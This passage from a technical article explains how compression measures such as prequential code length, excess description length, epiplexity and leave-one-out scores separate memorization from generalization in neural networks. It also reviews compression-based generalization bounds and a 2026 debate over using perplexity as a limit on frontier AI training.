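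Spreading the size of the weights over more data is fair if those data are new to the model and it predicts them as well as the earlier data. In that case, leaving out the weights entirely is harmless when the aim is to judge the model's predictions. The raw code length is then the loss on held-out data, measured in bits, and it doesn't show how much of the training set the model has memorized.

When a model has trained on the data it encodes, leaving out its weights can hide memorization completely. A program that contains the whole gigabyte of Wikipedia, word for word, has a raw rate close to zero on that text but an adjusted rate of about 100 per cent. Dividing the program's size by a thousand gigabytes of other text would make that size look negligible, even though the program would not have compressed any of the other text.

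Delétang and colleagues' raw figures may have a milder form of this problem. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so memorized articles may have helped it reach its rate of 8.3 per cent. The raw rate alone can't show how much they helped.

### Checking a published compression figure

A reader who comes across a compression figure can ask these questions about it:

1. **Did the model train on the data it compresses?** If it did, a raw figure is no evidence against memorization. An adjusted or prequential figure is better evidence, provided that the data contain few repeats. Removing exact copies may not be enough, as Voita and Titov's random tags show, since no two sentences need be the same for a stored word to be useful again.

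2. **What does the receiver already have?** In Blier and Ollivier's tests, the receiver has all the pictures, so their 45,300 bits cover only the labels. Voita and Titov's receiver also has the output of ELMo, and their code lengths leave out the cost of ELMo itself. This is reasonable because they want to know how easily a classifier can read the tags from that output. It would be a serious mistake if the shared model had trained on the labels, because the receiver would already have the answers.

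3. **What is the baseline?** If 90 per cent of a set of yes-or-no labels are "no", a code that ignores the inputs and uses only that frequency takes 0.47 bits per label. Compared with one bit per label, it seems to save more than half, though it has learned nothing about any input. Compression programs can also look worse than they are. Delétang and colleagues' language models worked on pieces of 2,048 bytes, and when gzip had to do the same, its rate on Wikipedia rose from 32.3 to 48.1 per cent. The rate for LZMA2, the method used by the program 7-Zip, rose from 23 to 50 per cent.

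## Separating information about single examples from shared structure

Different mixtures of rules and stored examples can have the same description length, as the example of 1,000 labels showed. To tell them apart, researchers have to compare the model's code lengths with the true source of the data, a set of new examples, a limit on computation, or a model trained without the example in question.

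### A source with known rules

Information about single examples is easiest to separate from shared structure when researchers designed the data source themselves. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial language with 60 tokens, divided into six categories of ten. Every string has one token from each of categories A to E, in that order, and a token from category U at the beginning or the end.

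An untrained model that treats all 60 tokens as equally likely needs 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits for a string. A model that knows the grammar perfectly, but not which strings were in the training set, needs one bit for the position of U and log₂ 10 bits for each token:

1 + 6 × log₂ 10 = 20.93 bits

All grammatical strings are equally likely, so knowing the grammar can save at most the difference, 14.51 bits. If a model encodes its training strings in fewer than 20.93 bits on average, the extra saving must come from information about those particular strings. Morris and colleagues measure unintended memorization with a similar subtraction, but they have to use a reference model, whereas Wang and colleagues can use the grammar itself.

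Wang and colleagues call the ABCDE part of a string the core, and there are 100,000 possible cores. They used 50,000 for training and kept 5,000 others for testing. Each core appeared with all ten U tokens in both positions, giving a million training strings, and they trained the models on these strings for about 128 passes.

Early in training, the code lengths for training strings and held-out strings fell together towards 20.93 bits in all three models. Later, the two larger models encoded training strings in fewer than 20.93 bits and held-out strings in more. Wang and colleagues also compared individual held-out strings with samples of training strings to see how often the training string had the shorter code, which would happen half the time by chance.

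| Model | Approximate capacity | Late in training | Training string had the shorter code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, width 8 | 7,000 bits | Both kinds of string near 20.93 bits | Slightly over 50% |
| 2 layers, width 32 | 100,000 bits | Moderate gap | About 88% |
| 4 layers, width 64 | 740,000 bits | Large gap | Nearly 100% |

The capacities are rough estimates based on the layer sizes and Morris and colleagues' 3.6 bits per weight, but they fit the results well. Recording which 50,000 of the 100,000 cores were in the training set takes about 100,000 bits, one yes or no per core. The smallest model had far too little capacity to store this list, while the largest had enough to store it seven times.

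Yet even the largest model learned the grammar first. Wang and colleagues present this as evidence against the view that models memorize until they run out of capacity and only then generalize. This is good evidence for data like theirs, but their grammar is very simple, and a model might well memorize examples first if the grammar were harder to learn.

A model that stores the list can encode each of the million training strings in log₂ 1,000,000 = 19.93 bits, only one bit less than with the grammar alone. Over the whole training set, this saves a million bits, and the list takes 100,000 bits to store, so storing it is the better choice under minimum description length. But a model that relies on the list gives held-out cores almost no probability, so their codes can become very long. The gap between training strings and held-out strings can therefore be much larger than the number of bits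 saved by storing the list.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues tested how long training affects the categories themselves. In this language, a token from category M always came before one from category N, and a P always came before a Q. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, or a point in space. The researchers fed their models artificial points on the line between the centre of the M tokens and the centre of the P tokens. Early in training, the models predicted an N from points nearer the M centre and a Q from points nearer the P centre, so the categories covered places where no actual token lay. After long training, the largest model usually still predicted an N after real M tokens but no longer did so even from their exact centre, which means memorization had damaged the abstraction instead of just adding to it.

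That model was trained on the same 8,000 strings about 4,000 times, without weight decay or dropout, two standard ways to discourage memorization. Commercial models are trained very differently, so the result shows what can happen to an abstraction but not what usually happens.

A model that has learned the grammar imperfectly could still average 20.93 bits by memorizing some strings to make up the difference. Savings beyond the known limit therefore give only a lower bound on how much the model has memorized. For English text or photographs, nobody knows the source well enough to calculate the limit.

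### Excess description length

Researchers who don't know the source can still set aside new examples from it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes this measure for a model trained on n labelled examples:

excess description length = prequential code length of the n labels − n × average code length of a new label under the final model

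The prequential code encodes each label before the model has trained on it. Subtracting the bits the final model would use to encode new labels from the same source removes whatever that model still can't predict. The remainder is how many more bits the labels took during training than new labels would take afterward.

The measure can separate rules from exceptions even when the totals are equal. With a good code, the earlier 200-bit rule with 50 exceptions among 1,000 eight-bit labels took about 890 bits, the same as an 890-bit rule with no exceptions would take. If an ideal learner spends exactly as many extra bits as the rule is long, the measure gives these results:

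| Data | Prequential code | 1,000 new labels under the final model | Excess description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 8,000 bits | 8,000 bits | 0 |
| 890-bit rule, no exceptions | 890 bits | 0 | 890 bits |
| 200-bit rule, 5% exceptions | 890 bits | 690 bits | 200 bits |

With random labels, no learner can do better than chance on a label it hasn't seen, so each label takes 8 bits on average when it first appears. Memorizing it afterwards doesn't help with new labels, which also take 8 bits each, so the excess description length is zero. Prequential regret is different because it subtracts the code length of the same training labels under the final network. If the network has memorized them all, that code length is zero and the regret is the full 8,000 bits. The gap between regret and excess description length is therefore an estimate of the information that helps only with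 the training examples.

Zero is the right answer only if the final model's predictions reflect that new labels are unpredictable. If repeated passes over random labels leave the model assigning 99 per cent probability to some label for every new item, each new label takes nearly 15 bits to encode, and the excess description length falls to about −6,600. Donoway and colleagues prove that the average excess description length can't be negative, but their proof assumes that no training step makes predictions on new data worse on average. They acknowledge that memorization can violate this assumption.

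Rules that apply to few inputs have little effect on the measure because it averages over all inputs. If a rule shortens the label's code by 8 bits on one input in 100, it lowers the average code length of a new label by 0.08 bits. About ten of the 1,000 training examples involve the rule, so learning it can add at most about 80 bits to the excess description length. If those rare inputs are warnings of a dangerous drug reaction, the measure is a poor guide to the value of the training.

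A single yes-or-no label carries at most one bit on average, but an unlikely label carries more. Suppose a learner considers 1,024 rules equally likely, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" to a particular question. The learner then gives "yes" a probability of 1/1,024. If the correct answer is "yes", the label takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits to send and leaves only one rule. If half the rules had given "yes", the label would have taken one bit and left 512 rules.

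Donoway and colleagues instead limit the contribution of a yes-or-no label to one bit, even if it singles out one rule among many. That limit is wrong in the case above. Their proposition assumes both that only one rule fits the example and that the rules are spread evenly over the possible labels. Both can be true only if there are as many labels as rules, and then encoding the label takes as many bits as picking out the rule.

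Their practical point still holds after the correction. A learner that weighs 1,024 rules correctly needs at most 10 bits in total to find the right one, however many later predictions depend on it. A model that can already add might respond to "What is 2 + 2?" with "4" or with "A simple addition problem", and one example can show which kind of answer the trainer wants. A small excess description length can therefore accompany a large change in behaviour, including when a small fine-tuning set changes a model widely.

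Donoway and colleagues developed the measure to distinguish bringing out an ability a model already has from teaching it a new one. They report experiments on arithmetic and reasoning with models of up to 14 billion weights. Small adapters began to fall behind full fine-tuning at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable weight for existing abilities, but only at 1 bit or more for new ones. Teaching a model multiplication first reduced the information needed for a later task by a factor of 10 to 100. Shuffling the labels brought the measure close to zero, as the theory predicts.

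Excess description length shows only whether what a model learned helps with the test set, not whether the model learned a rule. If the 100 items with arbitrary 8-bit labels from the earlier example recur in both training and testing, a model that memorizes the labels has an excess description length of about 800 bits.

The measure also lags behind what the model has stored. After 100 random draws, the model has seen about 63 of the 100 items, and encoding their labels has taken 507 bits. Because the model hasn't seen the other 37, encoding 100 new draws would take 293 bits, so the excess description length is only 214 bits.

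Excess description length also depends on training settings. A low learning rate makes a model improve slowly, which lengthens the prequential code, so two runs that end with equally good models can have different values.

### Epiplexity

Excess description length describes a particular training run. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asks how much structure a dataset offers to any learner with a given amount of computing power. Among all programs that run within the limit, it picks the one that minimizes

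length of the program + expected code length of the data under that program

The length of this program is the data's epiplexity, and the expected code length is the data's time-bounded entropy. The expectation covers all the datasets the source might have produced. Storing examples from one particular dataset in the program therefore has no benefit unless the source is likely to produce them again.

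For a series of fair coin tosses, the best program is very short, so the epiplexity is close to zero and nearly all the information is entropy. A string that repeats 01 has very little of either. The compute limit matters for data such as the output of a pseudorandom generator, a short program that expands a secret number into a long, random-looking sequence. With unlimited computation, a learner could find the secret number and describe the sequence in a few bits. Under a realistic limit, the learner can predict the sequence no better than coin tosses and has almost nothing to learn from it.

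Finzi and colleagues illustrate the split with cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that are on or off, and a fixed rule updates every cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict the result, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30, the models made no progress, so entropy was high and there was almost no epiplexity. Under rule 54, the models kept improving throughout training, and epiplexity was high. The programs that generated the three datasets were almost identical and used the same amount of computation.

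The amount of structure can also fall when the learner has more computing power. In another test with rule 54, epiplexity rose with the compute budget and then dropped abruptly. Beyond a certain budget, the best model worked through the intermediate steps one at a time, probably because it had learned the short rule itself. Models with smaller budgets had to learn more patterns to predict the same data.

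No one can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks of many sizes and look for the shortest total description at each budget. They roughly estimate the information in a network by its prequential regret, the area between the loss curve and the final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 5 to 3 bits per token over the first million tokens and then stays there, the area is ½ × 2 × 1,000,000 = 1 million bits. When a model sees each example once and predicts new data as well as its training data, this area equals the excess description length.

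The estimate is not rigorous, partly because it subtracts one upper bound from another, which need not give an upper bound on anything. It can also be wrong when a model overfits, because the area includes memorized bits if the final loss comes from training data that the model has memorized. Finzi and colleagues also use Qiu and colleagues' requential code, which is more rigorous but takes 2 to 10 times as long. The loss-curve estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods rank datasets in a broadly similar order.

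The best evidence that epiplexity matters for transfer comes from an experiment by Finzi and colleagues, who trained models on the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final board position and one with the position first. It is easy to work out the final position from the moves but hard to infer the moves from the final position. The position-first format had higher entropy, so it compressed less well, but it also had higher epiplexity. The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds of model on two new tasks. Despite training on data that compressed less well, the position-first model was much better at judging which side was ahead and by how much, but it was no better at solving chess puzzles.

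Finzi and colleagues also compared text, chess games and small images. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least, and more than 99 per cent of the information in the images was random detail. This fits the observation that training on text helps with a wider range of tasks than training on images does. But the comparison is weak evidence for a general law, because it covers only three kinds of data and they differ in many other ways.

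A third comparison used Adaptive Data Optimization, which adjusts the training mixture to favour texts whose loss is falling fastest. For a model with 1.3 billion weights, the method led to higher epiplexity and better results on a set of seven tasks and on two other text collections. The higher epiplexity is not surprising, since the method comes close to maximizing the area under the loss curve. The better results are more informative, but they might come from the particular texts the method chose.

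Finzi and colleagues caution that training on data with high epiplexity may not help with a new task, because a model can learn a lot of structure that is irrelevant to that task. For example, the extra structure in their position-first chess data did not improve performance on chess puzzles.

### Leaving one example out of training

None of these measures shows which examples a model has memorized. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, address this by comparing models trained with and without a particular document x:

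counterfactual memorization of x = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

Accuracy here is the share of tokens a model predicts correctly with its single best guess. Both groups of models learn from the same kind of data, so whatever they can infer about x from other documents cancels out.

Training a new set of models for every document would be hopelessly expensive. Zhang and colleagues instead took about 2.1 million documents from each of three text collections and trained 400 models per collection, each on a random quarter of the documents. For any given document, about 100 models had seen it and 300 had not, so the same 400 models provided a score for every document. These are some of the scores for news articles and other pages from news sites:

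| Document | Score |
|---|---|
| Announcement written entirely in capitals | 0.65 |
| Recipe for pork soup with wonton noodles | 0.58 |
| Report on a student's suspension from school | 0.28 |
| Template notice about new stock options | 0.04 |

Models that had seen the announcement in capitals correctly predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens than models that had not. The stock-option notice scored low because the collection contained many near-copies with different company names and prices, and a model could learn the wording from any of them. Some very difficult texts also scored low, because even the models that trained on them had failed to learn them.

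A low score therefore doesn't mean that a model can't recite a text. If a training set contains hundreds of copies of a *Harry Potter* novel, removing one would make almost no difference, so that copy would score close to zero even if the model could reproduce the whole book. Leaving one example out is a good way to find information that came from a single document, such as a private letter. For widely copied books, researchers would have to remove every copy or use an extraction test.

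It would also be too expensive to train 400 versions of a leading commercial model for this purpose. Zhang and colleagues' models had only about 112 million weights each. *TRAP* (2026) points out that two models, trained in the same way on random halves of the data, are enough for an unbiased estimate. But with only one pair, random variation between training runs makes the estimate for any one document noisy.

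### The same memory judged against different references

Whether stored information counts as structure depends on the reference. For example, suppose a model has learned the artificial grammar and also stored the list of 50,000 training cores. One researcher wants it to predict strings from the whole grammar, while another wants it to predict random draws from the million training strings.

| Measure | Source is the whole grammar | Source is the million training strings |
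|---|---|---|
| Known limit | 20.93 bits, so the list is example-specific | 19.93 bits, so the list is part of the source |
| Excess description length | The list lowers it by making unseen cores costlier | The list raises it by making new draws cheaper |
| Epiplexity | Excludes the list | Can include the list |

For epiplexity, the second column also depends on the amount of data and the compute limit. The list takes about 100,000 bits to store and saves one bit per string, so it shortens the description only if there are more than about 100,000 strings. If the compute limit allowed only models the size of Wang and colleagues' smallest, the list would not fit in the model, and the bit it could have saved per string would count as entropy.

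The leave-one-out score depends on what the researcher removes, but not on which source the researcher has in mind. Each core appears in 20 training strings, so removing one string would barely change the model's predictions for it. Removing all 20 would reveal that the model had stored the core.

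## What a short description shows about new data and about ability

Code lengths can also support a guarantee about how a model performs on unseen data. If the model's description is short compared with the number of training examples, its error on new data from the same source is unlikely to be much higher than its training error.

### The simplest guarantee

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a rule that someone wrote down before looking at any data and then tested on m independent examples. The chance that the rule's true error rate is more than ε above its error rate on those examples is at most e^(−2mε²). With 60,000 examples, the chance of a gap above one percentage point is at most e^(−12), or about six in a million.

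Training breaks this argument because it picks the rule after looking at the examples. Someone who tries a billion arbitrary rules will find some that fit the sample by luck. The solution is to decide on a total risk of being wrong, δ, and divide it among all the rules in advance. A rule with a codeword of L bits gets the share δ × 2^−L. The fractions 2^−L add up to at most 1, so the shares add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−2mε²) equal to a rule's share and solving for ε gives the guarantee:

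error on new data ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2m)

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every rule at once, including whichever one training picks. For 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the square root comes to:

| Length of the model's description | Percentage points added to the training error |
|---|---|
| 0 bits (rule fixed in advance) | 0.5 |
| 10,000 bits | 24 |
| 100,000 bits | 76 |
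| 16 million bits | 961 |

The last row corresponds to a network with a million 16-bit weights. The guarantee only limits that network's error rate to a figure above 100 per cent, so it gives no information about the network. Even if a network makes no mistakes in training, the limit reaches 100 per cent at about 173,000 bits, or 2.9 bits per example.

Memorized random labels are a good check on the formula. Storing 60,000 random yes-or-no labels takes about 60,000 bits, and for that many bits the formula allows an error of up to 59 per cent. The true error on new examples is 50 per cent, because the model can only guess their labels.

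The guarantee holds only if researchers fix the code before they see the data, as with any description length. The examples must also be independent draws from one source, so a collection full of near-copies has an effective m smaller than its number of examples. The new data must come from the same source, so the guarantee doesn't cover changed conditions.

### Compressing image networks enough to get a guarantee

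In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to networks that people had considered far too large for it. They took a network of 431,000 weights that reads the handwritten digits in MNIST, removed 98.5 per cent of the weights and rounded the rest to a few shared values, which left 8.1 kilobytes. Small changes to the remaining weights hardly affected the predictions, so the researchers could deduct another 1.9 kilobytes for precision the weights didn't need.

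A somewhat tighter version of the formula then guaranteed an error below 46 per cent. Random guessing among ten digits is wrong 90 per cent of the time, so the guarantee shows that the network learned something general. But the guarantee is very loose, since networks of this kind misread only about one digit in a hundred.

On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the guarantee was an error of at most 96.5 per cent, compared with 99.9 per cent for guessing. The pruned network's measured error on held-out photographs was about 40 per cent. Testing on held-out data is therefore much more informative than the guarantee, but the guarantee shows that a short description is enough to ensure some generalization.

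### Language models trained in a compressible form

Language models are much harder to cover. They have far more weights, and the usual loss has no upper limit, because a model that gives the correct token a probability near zero pays an enormous number of bits. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, dealt with the second problem by mixing a little guessing into the predictions:

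new probability = (1 − α) × model's probability + α ÷ number of tokens in the vocabulary

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and α = 0.1, no token can cost more than about 19 bits.

To get a short description, they restricted what training could change. They used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 124 million weights. The receiver can rebuild the starting weights from a short random seed, so these weights add almost nothing to the description. Training could alter some of the weight tables only by adding the product of two thin tables, as in a LoRA adapter. A fixed random formula computed the numbers in the thin tables from a much shorter list, which training could adjust. Only that list, rounded and compressed, and a few settings counted towards L.

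| | Restricted model | Ordinary GPT-2 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed loss, bits per token | 12.12 | 70.76 | 15.62 |
| Measured loss on held-out text | 10.53 | 4.35 | 15.62 |

The restricted model has a meaningful guarantee but often writes ungrammatical text. The ordinary model predicts far better, and its guarantee is worthless.

Lotfi and colleagues also got slightly better guarantees for restricted models with up to 849 million weights. They conclude that this disproves the claim that larger language models are "simply better at regurgitating their training data". That doesn't follow, because the guarantees apply to models that had little room to store anything and don't show how much an ordinary model of the same size memorizes.

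A follow-up paper reached models that people actually used. The first paper had to count each document as one example, because the tokens within a document depend on one another. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, used a different inequality that allows such dependence, so they could count every token. With 1.2 trillion tokens in the formula, a model can have a long description and still get a useful guarantee. They took Meta's Llama 2 models, rounded to about 2 bits per weight, and got these results:

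| Model | Guaranteed loss, bits per token | Guaranteed limit on wrong next-token guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 6.39 | 58.3% |
| Guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

The largest model predicts best but has the weakest guarantee, because its description is ten times as long as the smallest model's. With 1.2 trillion tokens, a description of 14 billion bits makes the square root in the formula about 0.06, which adds about 6 per cent of the loss's possible range to the bound. A description of 140 billion bits adds about 20 per cent.

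A guarantee based on counting tokens covers only contexts that occur in the text used to calculate it. If one document contains "The committee will meet again on Tuesday", the guarantee covers the same opening followed by "Friday", but not a new document. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the result still requires generalization, since most contexts have many plausible continuations. They also found that an estimate of the quantity they bound correlates closely with how well GPT-2 models of different sizes do on other tasks. This correlation is reasonable evidence, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

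The same paper includes a more direct test of what compression removes. The researchers trained one GPT-2 model on number sequences generated by short formulas, and another on random sequences of the same numbers. They then stored the weights at lower and lower precision. Both models lost accuracy, but the one trained on random sequences lost it much faster. Compressing a trained model therefore seems to destroy stored examples before it destroys patterns, which gives some support to the idea that small models favour structure.

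### Prequential regret as a predictor of generalization

Yang and colleagues use prequential regret, which is the prequential code length minus the code length under the final network. They can calculate it from the training set alone, without compressing the weights.

In October 2026 they reported results for 540 image networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different depths and training settings. The correlation between a network's regret and the gap between its training loss and test loss was 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. For a rival estimate of the information in the weights, the correlation was only 0.25. The correlation with regret was similarly strong for 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Three of these were exceptions with negative regret, and they had learned so little that they got fewer than a quarter of their own training examples right.

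Part of the correlation follows from how the regret is defined. The network that scores the last blocks of labels has trained on most of the data but not on those blocks, so its loss on them is close to its test loss. If the final network fits the training labels almost perfectly, the regret and the gap both consist almost entirely of loss on unseen labels. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that short descriptions lead to generalization, though the regret is still useful to someone with no data to spare for testing.

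Yang and colleagues also prove that the average regret is at least as large as the average description length of the trained network. The proof assumes that the trained network gives the training labels at least as high a probability as an observer would who knew the final weights and how training works. This assumption fails when the network underfits, because it then gives the labels a low probability. It also fails when the network memorizes so strongly that the observer could identify the labels almost exactly from the weights, so the proof doesn't cover the networks for which a measure of memorization would matter most.

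The guarantee about new data that they derive from the regret is empty, however small the regret is. Suppose researchers randomly split 60,000 examples into 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, and the network gets every training example right and every test example wrong. If the 10,000 errors were fixed beforehand, the chance of a split that puts them all in the test set would be one divided by the number of possible splits. The theorem's description length includes the information needed to specify the split, so the theorem can exclude only outcomes even less likely than that, and it can't exclude this one, which is the worst possible.

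Yang and colleagues leave language models to future work. They name large-scale pretraining as a setting where their assumptions would be hard to meet, since those assumptions require the network to fit its training data almost perfectly.

### Why a long description doesn't prove poor generalization

All these guarantees set upper limits on error, so the error may still be low when the limit is high, as with the ordinary GPT-2 model.

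A model's description may be long because the code is wasteful, and there may be a much shorter one that nobody has found. Qiu and colleagues' requential code described language models in about one bit per weight, whereas the usual file uses 16 or 32.

The extra bits may also be real but harmless. For example, attaching an encyclopedia to a calculator program makes its description gigabytes longer, but the program still adds correctly.

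The reverse inference is safer, because Zhou and colleagues prove that if a training method overfits heavily, its models must have long descriptions on average. A heavily overfitted model does much better on its training examples than on new ones, so its weights must contain enough information to tell the two apart. To test this, the researchers replaced varying shares of CIFAR-10's labels with random ones and trained networks to fit every label. Every network could lose half its weights with almost no effect, even when all the labels were random. When the researchers removed more weights, the networks trained on a larger share of random labels lost accuracy sooner.

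### When accuracy requires memorization

Memorization can even be necessary for good predictions. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued this in 2020 for data with a long tail, meaning many kinds of examples that are each rare but together make up a sizable share of the data.

Suppose a tenth of all data consists of 10,000 rare kinds, each making up one example in 100,000, and knowing the correct label for one kind doesn't help predict the labels for the others. In a training set of 100,000 examples, each rare kind appears once on average, and about 3,700 of them appear exactly once. A learner that stores the labels of those single examples will get new examples of the same kinds right, provided it recognizes them. If it instead ignores anything it has seen only once, it will get nearly all of them wrong, which adds about 3.7 percentage points to its error on new data.

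When the training data contains only one example of a kind, the learning algorithm has no way to determine whether that kind will come up again or whether the example is an outlier or a labelling mistake. To do as well as possible on rare kinds, it has to store some useless labels too.

Under minimum description length, storing a label that occurs only once takes at least as many bits as it saves, so the shortest description leaves the label out, even though storing it improves predictions on new data.

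Gavin Brown, Feldman and colleagues took the argument further in 2021 by constructing tasks in which an accurate learner must store nearly everything about many of its examples, including details irrelevant to the answer. In one task, the examples of each kind are long strings of bits that match in a few fixed positions and are random in the rest. A learner that has seen only one example of a kind can't tell which positions are fixed, so it has to store almost the entire string, including the random bits, to recognize the next example.

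These results depend on the data. A model learning arithmetic doesn't need to store individual sums, because one rule covers them all. But much of what people ask language models about is closer to the long tail of rare facts, such as the birthplace of a minor poet, and a model that kept only general patterns would answer those questions less well.

A model without enough room for such facts accepts some falsehoods instead of simply leaving facts out. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study a model that has to tell a set of random facts from a far larger number of plausible falsehoods. To accept every fact but only one falsehood in 1,000, the model needs about 10 bits per fact (log₂ 1,000). If it has only 3 bits per fact and still accepts every fact, it accepts one falsehood in eight.

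Guo and Li prove that when memory is limited and the score is the usual loss, the best strategy is to be highly confident that all the facts are true and equally confident that some of the falsehoods are. They saw the same tendency in small transformers trained on random strings and in larger models fine-tuned on book identification numbers. Random facts contain nothing to abstract, and the best lossy model of them makes confident mistakes, so Conklin's argument that a lossy format has to abstract does not apply to them.

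### Compression and benchmark scores

The guarantees concern the task the model was trained on. People who say that compression is intelligence usually mean, more broadly, that a model that compresses text well will also be good at answering questions, writing programs and solving problems.

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this on 31 models from many developers. They measured how many bits per character each model needed for web pages, computer code and mathematics papers from the second half of 2023, the newest text they could get, and compared the results with scores on 12 benchmarks. Models that needed fewer bits scored higher, with a correlation of −0.93, and a straight line predicted the average score to within about three percentage points. The text was probably new to most of the models, so it was reasonable to leave the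 size of their weights out of the bit count.

Compression of mathematics papers was a much better guide to mathematics scores than compression of general web pages. When a benchmark asked models to solve mathematical problems by writing programs, compression of a mixture of code and mathematics papers fit the scores better than compression of either alone. The study therefore supports the claim that a model good at predicting one kind of text tends to do well on related tasks, but it is weaker support for a single scale of intelligence.

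Some models scored higher than their compression predicted. The largest exceptions in mathematics were Alibaba's Qwen models, which had apparently trained on some of the benchmark questions, so Huang and colleagues left them out of the mathematics fit. The team also tested only base models, which have been through only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later training makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, even if it becomes more useful. Testing only base models seemed a minor limitation in early 2024, but it became central to a dispute in late 2026.

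### Perplexity as a limit on AI development

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes most AI methods as ways to use the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large dataset. He proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the loss in bits per token. A model with a loss of one bit per token has a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

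OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its own base models on company code that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for the AI evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data, which show log-perplexity falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

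Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross each one until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed evolving limits of this kind on 30 November, according to The Next Web.

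A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on computing power because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same computing power, and perplexity reflects those improvements. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter from METR who makes this point but doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. It doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a program rewards them for good answers. Developers can also shift the number by changing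 how they train the model or format the test. And a cap would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make progress.

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives figures for the first of these drawbacks:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
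| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. They score far above GPT-4o at nearly the same loss. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table, but o3 scores 12 points higher. The gap is smaller among three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which score 130, 133 and 140 at almost equal loss. In 2024 a straight line could relate compression to ability across 31 models, but that relationship no longer holds when later training differs this much.

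The smoothing that Lotfi and colleagues used illustrates the second drawback. If a developer mixed 10 per cent random guessing into a model's predictions, the loss would rise by up to 0.15 bits per token, or about 0.1 in the natural logarithms that developers normally use. The model would still rank the same token first every time. If OpenAI's figures use natural logarithms, a rise of 0.1 would be larger than the change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. A limit would therefore need rules for measuring perplexity and someone to check that developers follow them.

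Even honest developers can get loss figures that are not comparable. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If a word takes 4 bits to encode, a model that treats it as one token has a loss of 4 bits per token, while a model that splits it in two has a loss of 2. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by counting bits per character, but that would not be enough here because each company also measures loss on its own private code. For now, outsiders can compare how fast the two companies' losses are falling, but not the losses themselves.

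How much a cap would slow progress depends on how fast models can improve without a lower loss. Ivanov estimates this for reasoning models with downloadable weights in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on a capability index rose about half as fast as those of the best such models overall (plausible range 35 to 75 per cent). If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it is, especially since a cap would give those companies a strong reason to work harder on everything except pretraining.

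## Whether the model has learned the intended concept

A model can learn a general rule, store few individual examples and predict new data well, and still have learned the wrong rule. Suppose a developer wants a program that distinguishes photographs of water birds from those of land birds. If all the water birds in the training set are on water and all the land birds are on land, a rule based on beaks and feet and a rule based only on the background both classify every training photograph correctly. The background rule is a shortcut, because it fails on a photograph of a duck on a lawn.

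If two rules give the same answers on the training data, encoding the labels takes the same number of bits with either rule. The minimum description length principle then selects the rule with the shorter description, which is probably the one that detects water rather than the one that recognizes the anatomy of water birds. Held-out photographs from the same source don't reveal that the model has learned to detect water instead of birds, and any guarantee about new data from that source holds for both rules.

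### Rules that fit the training data equally well

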